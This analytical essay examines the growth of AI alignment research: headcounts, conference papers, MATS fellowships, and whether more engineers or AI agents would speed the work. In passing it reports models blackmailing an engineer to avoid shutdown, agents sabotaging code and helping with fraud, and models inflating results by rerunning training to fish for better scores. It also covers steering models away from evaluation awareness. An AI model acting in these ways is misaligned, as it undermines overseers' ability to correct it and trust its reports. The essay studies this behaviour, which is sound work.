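Theory might have held the field back. In 2017 the prominent researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. LeCun replied that rejecting a successful method because it lacks a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. Wentworth uses the same image to criticise alignment researchers who choose easy experiments. Both think researchers prefer to work where their own tools apply, but LeCun is objecting to a preference for theory and Wentworth to a preference for easy experiments.

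ImageNet scores were also more informative than statisticians had reason to expect. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, but thousands of researchers had used the same data, so they might just have been fitting their programs to its quirks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that when other researchers collected new photographs by the original procedure, the programs did 11–14% worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held up on quite different collections of images.

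So a benchmark can reliably rank two programs without reliably measuring how good either one is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* observes that people who defend benchmarks usually have in mind their use as a compass, which shows the direction of improvement, while critics attack their use as a certificate that a system has reached a certain standard. The ImageNet evidence supports using benchmarks as a compass much better than it supports using them as a certificate.

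Language models have also made benchmarks a less reliable guide. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems defends the record of benchmarks but explains that evaluators no longer know what a model saw in training. A weaker model may score higher because its training data contained more material like the test. Hardt recommends training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Many tests also combine scores from dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few poor models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many of the benchmarks developers advertise are presented as measures of knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly cover science and mathematics.

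### What a narrow field can miss

A field that judges ideas by their current scores may abandon those that need more time. Researchers had built neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods scored better until the mid-2010s, when neural networks had better hardware, more data and improved training methods. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such ideas survive only if somebody keeps working on them while they score worse than the alternatives. They point out that translation research produced the attention mechanism, which lets a network relate each word to every other word in a text. Attention became the basis of modern language models and then of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, although nobody could have justified funding translation research in order to study proteins.

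The examples are persuasive, but they were chosen in hindsight and leave out the many ideas that researchers were right to drop. Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmarks eventually vindicated neural translation. Another of their examples suggests that human judgement can make up for the lack of a benchmark score. In 2014 the inventors of a new way to generate images did not claim that their pictures were better than those from existing methods. One reviewer doubted that their paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited in machine learning.

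A field can also excel at its benchmark without answering the scientific question that motivated it. AlphaFold2 won biologists' competition to predict protein shapes so convincingly that two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. But predicting a protein's final shape doesn't explain how it folds, and Koch and Peterson say that biologists were no closer to understanding that process. The predicted shape is enough for many drug designers, but most of the work of understanding folding remains to be done.

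Lotfi and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as researchers evaluate whether AI systems are safe and aligned as well as capable. People partly have to decide what counts as safe behaviour, whereas whether a translation program works or a predicted protein shape is right depends largely on facts outside the test. Lotfi and colleagues also say nobody has yet shown that higher scores on safety tests correlate with real progress.

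Suppose model A breaks its developer's rules in 2% of test cases and model B in 4%. If these scores behave like ImageNet's, A will probably do better than B outside the test as well, but its failure rate there could be 1% or 20%. A developer can choose between the two models from their ranking alone, but needs the actual failure rates to decide whether either is safe to release. The test may also omit the situations where a failure would do the most harm, in which case engineers could halve both models' failure rates on the test every year without learning anything about those situations.

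## Who has entered alignment research and what they study

Machine learning researchers have moved into safety work in large numbers. Three leading conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, and most of the new papers came from people with no visible tie to specialist safety organisations. Those organisations also roughly doubled their technical staff between 2022 and 2025. Generalist engineers are much harder to find in the records, partly because they seldom write papers. Most of the counts cover AI safety as a whole, which includes alignment and related work such as preventing misuse of AI systems.

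### Counting the researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The author listed about 70 organisations and guessed the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. By the same method, about 500 people worked in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs, up from 100.

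Doubling in three years means growth of 26% a year, but the analysis gives 21%, from a curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. The author assumed that every organisation had always had its present staff, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early numbers and makes later growth look slower. One reader remembered at most 30 such researchers in the whole field in 2015, and the author agreed that the estimate of about 50 for that year was too high.

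The 2025 figure is probably too low. It covers specialist organisations and some university groups, so it misses independent researchers such as Wentworth and many academics who work on safety under another name. It also omits several Chinese groups, and it lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a researcher counts about 18. Another reader noticed that each new version of the analysis had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true number for 2025 might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. The author attributes part of the revision to the change of model.

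Counts for the big AI companies vary most. The analysis lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated the safety staff at these three companies and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, including some 200 at OpenAI. Replacing the three company figures with Olson's number would raise the total from about 600 to nearly 900. But Olson's estimate has no clear definition of safety work, and may include people who run product filters as well as researchers.

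Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. If growth continued at 21–26%, the same method would now give a count of about 730 to 760 people. The growth up to 2025 was already an influx, since at least 300 people joined a field of 300 within three years.

### What the conference papers are about

In 2026 a small team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

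| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share of accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers accepted at the conferences rose 111-fold from 2019 to 2026. The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall, and safety's share of them rose 25-fold. Academic interest in alignment had been growing since about 2020, mainly because alignment methods turned out to make language models more useful.

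The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. The table shows the six largest and some of the smaller ones.

| Subject | What researchers study | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works internally | 657 |
| Alignment training | How to train a model to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | How to resist inputs designed to cause errors | 298 |
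| Red-teaming | How to find failures by attacking a model | 286 |
| Safeguards | How to block harmful uses and outputs | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise work that people cannot easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Whether a model could do serious harm | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | Whether a model hides what it is doing | 34 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 |
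| Control | How to limit the harm a misaligned model could do | 9 |

The four largest subjects account for 73% of the papers, and agent foundations accounts for 1.2%. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Some researchers think recruitment itself favours problems that are easy to finish, but these totals can't be used to test that because they don't measure how hard each problem was.

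The classification is broad and some of its boundaries are unclear. A paper that explains a model's decisions could be classed as interpretability, which counts as safety, or as explainability, which does not. Removing interpretability would cut the total to 1,671. Many papers on robustness or alignment training would also interest a company that only wanted a more reliable product. Authors may have started to mention safety in their abstracts as it became fashionable, which would exaggerate the growth. But even if half of the 2026 papers did not belong, about 500 would remain, compared with nine in 2019.

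Conference papers also give a distorted picture of what full-time safety researchers do. The nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute all test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Together they had about a sixth of the field's people in the 2025 headcount (100 of roughly 600), yet dangerous capability evaluations make up only 2.4% of the conference papers. Evaluators publish much of their work as reports instead. METR's largest project in early 2026 was a report on whether AI agents inside the leading companies could run without permission.

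Theory is easy to miss for a similar reason, since much of it appears on the Alignment Forum. But the headcount also shows few people in agent foundations, with eight across three active groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the subject, had ten before it left technical research for advocacy in 2024. The headcount leaves out independent theorists, so the real number is higher, but both sources show that few people hold paid positions in this area.

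### Authors from outside the field

The classification study also searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. Papers without such a tie rose from 4 to 804, accounting for 85% of the increase. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the ties, but including them would raise the 150 to about 167 and hardly change the result.

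Most of these authors are probably machine learning researchers at universities and companies, since such people dominate the three conferences. It is harder to tell how many have changed fields, because a professor who writes one paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules adds as much to the total as a student who takes up alignment for good. The archive of computational linguistics papers had the same weakness, because speech engineers could appear in it without changing fields.

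A machine learning researcher who takes up safety usually keeps the same conferences, the same methods and much of the same literature. That is a small pivot by Hill and colleagues' measure, so the average penalty for moving should also be small. The researcher also already knows how to write a paper that reviewers will accept, while a software engineer with ten years' experience and no publications has to learn how and may never want to.

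### Fellowships

Many people without an established research career enter through fellowships, which pay them to work with an experienced researcher for a few months. AI safety research fellowships may produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 headcount. These graduates can't simply be added to that headcount, because some fellowships are short or remote, some graduates leave the field, and others are counted twice. Among 647 participants and alumni of nine programmes, 139 had done more than one fellowship.

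The best-documented programme is MATS, which runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London, with some places for remote fellows. MATS (2026) reports that it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021 and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Applicants do not need machine learning experience, and many successful fellows have come from mathematics, physics, policy or security studies. A quick hand count of alumni from several fellowships also suggested that about 80% stayed in safety, while about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. These figures do not show how many would have entered the field without a fellowship.

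Applications have grown much faster than places. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by a co-director of MATS, reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. It also reports that applications are growing by more than 50% a year, while the number of working researchers is growing by 25%.

For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 received offers, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS's unsigned analysis of its records. Applicants could choose several tracks, and 1,683 chose experimental research while 687 chose theory. So nearly a third were at least willing to do theory, which may be broader than agent foundations. Of those who chose theory, 36 (5.2%) received offers, compared with 6.4% of those who chose experimental research. These offers may not all have been for theory projects, because many applicants chose both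 tracks.

A companion analysis, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, suggests that applicants became more academic, at least for a while. The share with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts. In the fourth, another 36% had a master's degree and 35% a bachelor's. The figures don't show what applicants studied or whether they had worked as engineers.

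MATS does assess engineering ability, but gives more weight to research. In 2026 it scored applicants to the experimental track by the formula

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

R stands for research skills, S for soft skills and T for technical skills. The technical score is a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Since technical skills count for 35% of the total, software engineering counts for 10.5%. MATS also multiplies the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience is in a distant subject. Suppose two applicants would both score 80 out of 100 for research skills before this adjustment, but one has worked on closely related problems and the other on distant ones. Research skills count for half the total, so the first applicant gets 40 points for them and the second gets 24. Software engineering can add at most 10.5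 points, which is not enough to close the 16-point gap.

MATS (2026) found over three cohorts that scores on a standard coding test predicted which applicants got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Coding skill may still matter in research. Mentors rated only the people who got in, most of whom could code well, and differences among good programmers may matter less than the difference between good and poor ones. The importance of coding skill also depends on the project. Mentors working on control and oversight favoured strong software engineers, while those working on interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills.

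People disagree about whether the quality of fellows has changed. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* complained that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. The co-director disagreed, said that measures of technical ability had risen, and suggested that the commenter was noticing a shift from theoretical to experimental mentors. MATS found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which suggests neither a decline nor an improvement. But the mentors changed during that time and may have been looking for different things.

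### Software engineers and the shortage of senior people

No source counts the software engineers who have moved into alignment, but interviews with employers suggest that some of them already worked at the leading AI companies. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described two kinds of safety job at these companies. Researchers test new ideas, while engineers build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The engineering job requires senior software engineers, and the companies mostly choose people they already employ. Such an engineer can start working on alignment without joining a fellowship, changing employer or publishing a paper, so the usual counts would miss them.

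METR also hires generalist engineers directly. METR (2026) advertised a job managing the cloud systems on which it tests AI models, often in thousands of separate software environments at once, with a salary of $285,548 to $428,581. Candidates needed at least eight years of experience with cloud infrastructure, while familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" was a plus but not required. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that it hired researchers from top doctoral programmes that spring and gave permanent jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors.

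METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in August 2026 that a lack of talent, not money, was the main limit on AI safety research. METR had 35 staff, wanted to be many times larger and was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview. A METR researcher said he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people.

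A shortage of talent is hard to separate from a shortage of money, because METR competes for staff with companies that can offer shares as well as salaries. Barnes's appeal for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* called hiring researchers and engineers the central constraint but said fundraising limited it to some degree. METR was still asking for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The August statement is therefore good evidence that METR could not find enough suitable people at the salaries it offered, but weaker evidence that the field as a whole has enough money.

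Employers report a shortage even though fellowships turn away more than nine applicants in ten. Interviews by MATS suggest this is because organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners. They therefore look for people who can work almost unaided, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. At that ratio, accepting all 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 would have required more than 1,800 mentors, about three times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 headcount.

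An experienced software engineer may be able to run METR's servers with little supervision but still need a mentor to choose a research question. The employers that MATS interviewed mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. These employers expected AI to take over more of that work, and most of the technical organisations thought people who could start new lines of research would become more valuable within two years.

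## What more engineers would speed up in alignment research

More engineers would mainly speed up building tests and running experiments in alignment research. They would do little to speed up choosing the question or working out what the results mean. AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so an engineer who joins the field today would contribute something different from one who joined in 2021.

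### One project from start to finish

An empirical alignment project has roughly five steps: framing a question, building a test, running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what they imply for other AI systems. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) went through all five in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Kutasov and colleagues' question came from an earlier Anthropic study, which found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. A developer can train a model not to blackmail anyone in that story, but the model may learn nothing that applies outside it. They looked for training that would also improve behaviour in situations unlike the training examples.

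The researchers needed a test based on fictional dilemmas, as well as separate audits that looked for bad behaviour in other situations. They then trained some older Claude models on cases like those in the test. They trained others on advising people who faced ethical dilemmas, on stories about AIs behaving well, or on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

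Practice on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on the audits. Practice at advising other people on their dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test gave the models dilemmas of their own. The stories and documents helped too. One interpretation, which the paper's title suggests, is that the models did better when they learned reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it.

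Engineers could have written the software for the dilemmas, produced training material faster and scored the answers automatically. They would have contributed less to the decision to include separate audits, which the main conclusion depended on. Without the audits, training on cases similar to the test would have looked successful, and running the experiments faster would not have revealed the mistake.

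The results' implications for future models are less clear. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies how models work internally, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. But it means that a method that worked on older models and fictional dilemmas may not work on a new model doing real tasks.

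Researchers also keep finding new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. An engineer can quickly turn a known failure into a test that anyone can run, but someone first has to think to look for it.

### How much faster a whole project gets

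Suppose engineering takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and something makes the engineering k times faster. The other work still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the engineering now takes p/k. The whole project therefore speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Under what computer designers call Amdahl's law, the part of a project that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole project can become. In a ten-month project with six months of engineering, the engineering share of the time is p = 0.6. If the engineering becomes three times faster, it takes two months and the project takes six, which makes the project about 1.67 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the other four months would remain, so the project could never become more than 2.5 times as fast.

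| Engineering's share of the work | Engineering 3 times faster | Engineering 10 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.26 | 10 |

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody seems to have measured for alignment research. It must be low for a theorist who works mostly on paper and high for a team that trains dozens of models. For AI research in general, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* makes a start. It divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Adding up the hours people spend on each task could give an estimate of p. But the list came from published work and brainstorming, and a small alignment team may divide its time quite differently.

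The formula also assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but quick experiments can shorten them. If researchers can test a hunch in a day, they don't need to spend a month arguing about whether to test it, so the whole project may speed up by more than the formula predicts. But hiring three times as many engineers seldom makes the engineering three times faster, because they have to coordinate with one another and training runs take just as long.

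### A tool and an evaluation

Interpretability researchers often want to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes as its main example a project on this question, in which Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness that it was being evaluated. In a simple form of steering, researchers record a model's internal activity on prompts that look like tests and prompts that don't, then subtract the average difference from its activity as it answers new prompts. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on suspecting a test.

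Much of interpretability research is engineering. The software has to read and alter the activity of a model spread across many chips, for thousands of conversations. In *Towards a new paradigm for interpretability*, a doctoral fellowship proposal, Hanna says that most interpretability studies rely on purpose-built setups. The methods that give the most robust results are brittle and hard to use, so researchers fall back on less reliable ones. An engineer who built a dependable shared tool would make every study that used it faster to build and run, and would improve the evidence by making the better methods practical.

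Researchers would still have to find out what the difference between the two sets of prompts represents. It might be the model's suspicion that it is being tested, or only the stilted wording that tests tend to have. Researchers would need control experiments to separate the two, and choosing those experiments takes knowledge of how models behave.

Demand for tools that monitor models' internal activity is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read the written reasoning may miss more. The team wants to monitor internal activity directly, during training and after release, which requires software that works reliably on very large systems.

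Evaluations give engineers a similar opening. METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators first estimate how long an expert needs for each task. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

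P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and b measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR says its limited capacity leads it to measure some models well after their release and skip others. Engineers could reduce that delay by automating the setup, keeping the test environments running and catching broken tasks. They could do less to speed up timing people on the tasks, since a 27-hour task takes a person 27 hours however good the software is. Faster measurement also would not show whether success on these tasks predicts success at work that is harder to score.

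### The appeals for engineers and what employers wanted

In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. Major safety laboratories wanted to interview anyone who could write a substantial pull request, or proposed code change, for a big machine learning library. In a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Jones (2021) said that such changes were "what all our research reduces to".

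The release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 prompted much of this appeal for engineers. The model did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks, so safety researchers now had a system worth experimenting on, but few of them had the skills to run experiments on a model that large. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended the appeal to web developers, designers and product managers.

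What employers wanted had changed slightly by 2024. That year MATS interviewed hiring managers and leaders at safety organisations and sorted the people they wanted into three types. Connectors start new lines of research, iterators run experiments within an existing line and judge what to try next, and amplifiers manage and support other researchers.

| Employer | Most wanted | Next most wanted |
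|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Iterators need to program well, but they also need to notice when an experiment has gone wrong and choose a better one. The survey therefore supports recruiting experimenters more than programmers, whom it lists separately and only for the smallest organisations. A software engineer could become an iterator, especially on projects where researchers have to build their own tools.

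Amplifiers have since moved up the list. About 18 months after the survey, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that they were the "low hanging fruit" for anyone trying to expand the field. Interviews that MATS held in late 2025 support this, as they found a shortage of senior supervisors. MATS calls the interviews a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. They also covered different organisations from the 2024 survey, so small differences between the two sets of results are weak evidence of a change in demand.

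METR advertised well-paid jobs for both researchers and cloud engineers in 2026, which shows that engineers are still in demand for some work. But vacancies are a poor guide to what a field lacks, because employers advertise only for needs they recognise, and an organisation working on the wrong question may not realise it.

### When mentors and good questions run short

The bottleneck formula describes a single project. A field runs many projects at once, and if they all need the same few people, those people's time limits how many the field can finish.

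Suppose each project needs six months of an engineer's time and two months of a senior researcher's. One senior researcher can handle six projects a year. With one engineer, the group finishes two projects a year, and the senior researcher is free for eight months. A second and third engineer would each add two projects a year, so at this stage Jones's appeal is right. With three engineers, the senior researcher is fully occupied. A fourth adds nothing unless the senior researcher spends less time on each project, which may mean choosing questions less carefully or checking results less thoroughly.

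Hiring a second senior researcher would then help only if more engineers came too. Senior researchers and engineers complement each other, and whichever group is scarcer at a given moment looks like the true shortage. A new team might want one or two managers and five to ten experimenters, so the field can need more experimenters than managers even when managers are harder to find.

MATS found a shortage of supervisors, which suggests that senior researchers' time is now the tighter limit in much of the field. Some of today's newcomers will become mentors, but that takes years.

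Experienced engineers who build a shared interpretability tool or run an established evaluation largely avoid this limit, because they need advice mainly at the start. Those who want their own research question need a mentor, and if Wentworth is right that the field has not yet found the right questions, even an experienced mentor may steer them toward the wrong one.

### What human engineers add to AI agents

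Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected AI to take over engineering before it took over generating ideas. By May 2026, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reported that AI developers were increasingly using AI to write code, write tests and check code.

The tasks that models can complete have also got much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They find that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

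METR also asked models to design new evaluations, a task closer to the early steps of an alignment project. Its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models could do much of the programming an evaluation needs but could not yet decide what was worth evaluating.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question, from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its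 training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, graphics processors, web access and $3,000 worth of model use.

The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug fix. They debugged their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed the bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

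Both papers still failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

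So the agents were fast at building and running experiments but poor at deciding which experiments would answer the question. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The study does not show how the stronger models released since then would do.

Even the engineering can fall short when the goal is a new method that works. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one they had not seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed training and, adjusted for that, achieved 15% of the published technique's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

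Both models also reported inflated results, repeating almost identical training runs until luck produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average overstate its performance by about one and a half points. Newer models that seemed to know the published technique did not fully match it either, and Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

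AI agents have done better on alignment problems where they could score their attempts. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, agents proposed fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour. The company calls the results "early positive signals" that it could soon automate this part of training. It adds that its tests only approximate real-world misalignment, and that it did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. These two issues were also the hard questions in *Teaching Claude Why*.

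Anthropic's pace of development gives a rough idea of how far automation has gone. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

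By the bottleneck formula, if engineering were 60% of the work and AI sped up nothing else, doubling the overall pace would require engineering to become six times faster, and tripling it would be impossible. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. If that is right, either engineering is more than 60% of the work or AI has begun to speed up the other steps. Anthropic suggests the latter, saying that people now make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But those may include the few decisions on which a project depends. Alignment research may also speed up less than capabilities research, because it is harder to tell whether a model has become safer than whether it has become more capable.

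Automation reduces what an extra engineer can add. If AI made the six months of engineering in the ten-month project ten times faster, the project would take 4.6 months, of which only 0.6 would be engineering. A human engineer who then made that engineering three times faster would cut the total to 4.2 months, making the project about 1.1 times as fast, compared with 1.67 times for the same improvement before AI. Halving the four months spent on framing and interpretation would now make the project almost 1.8 times as fast.

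This calculation leaves out the time people need to check the agents' work. Owen and Bye could not take either model's claims at face value and had to verify each result. If checking takes 1.4 months, the project is back to six months, and much of the time AI saved is lost. Good engineers are well suited to checking because they are used to tracing errors through systems they did not write and distrusting results that look too good. They can also build tools to speed up checking, such as software that counts how many times an agent repeated an experiment before reporting a score.

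## Whether more engineers would narrow alignment research

Engineers can speed up the experiments that alignment researchers choose to run, but a large influx of engineers could also change which experiments get chosen. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem from December 2024, John Wentworth argues that the field has already settled on easy problems. He had hoped that alignment research would acquire a paradigm and then advance much faster. By the time he wrote the postmortem, he had almost given up that hope, because most researchers seemed to work on problems where they could get results rather than on those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. Many people in the field reject this diagnosis, and the available counts of people and papers can't show whether it is correct.

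### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth begins with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its trainers can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. His results are easy to see, but whether they make humanity safer is hard to measure. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, as it would under any rule that renews only visible successes. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might also be the right ones, since this selection would favour them either way.

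He thinks AI companies select theories in a similar way. Suppose the head of a company wants to build advanced AI before anyone else and needs a safety strategy. One prominent thinker predicts that alignment is very hard and incompatible with a race, while another holds views that could be stretched to justify racing. The company adopts the second thinker's views, and its staff end up with an even more convenient version of them.

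Newcomers also turn away from hard problems without any pressure from funders. A third invented researcher, Carol, studies the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. People might then never notice a failure, so they could not learn from it by trial and error. Carol briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She may later say that she is making partial progress, or helping with near-term AI systems that will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, people in Carol's position never ask whether the easier work helps, because their friends treat it as useful.

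Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. In his account, most newcomers arrive through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and most club members are ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He wants people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral researcher in physics, who he thinks tend to see immediately how to approach the hard problems. He doesn't require the credential, and has only an undergraduate degree himself, but he thinks doctorates in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, now give people less general technical skill. He has tried training people instead, and found no substitute for years of study. He wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present field, so that their peers reward progress on hard problems.

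Wentworth was writing about students, not experienced engineers, but ten years of running web services would not supply the background he considers necessary. That experience would make easy problems even easier to finish, so on his model an influx of generalist engineers would strengthen the selection he describes.

### What critics replied

Thomas Kwa, who had also disputed Wentworth's reading of Kuhn, later reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* and judged it unhelpful on balance. He agrees that researchers sometimes choose a problem only because it is easy. But he thinks much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible, because researchers should consider how likely they are to solve a problem as well as how much it matters.

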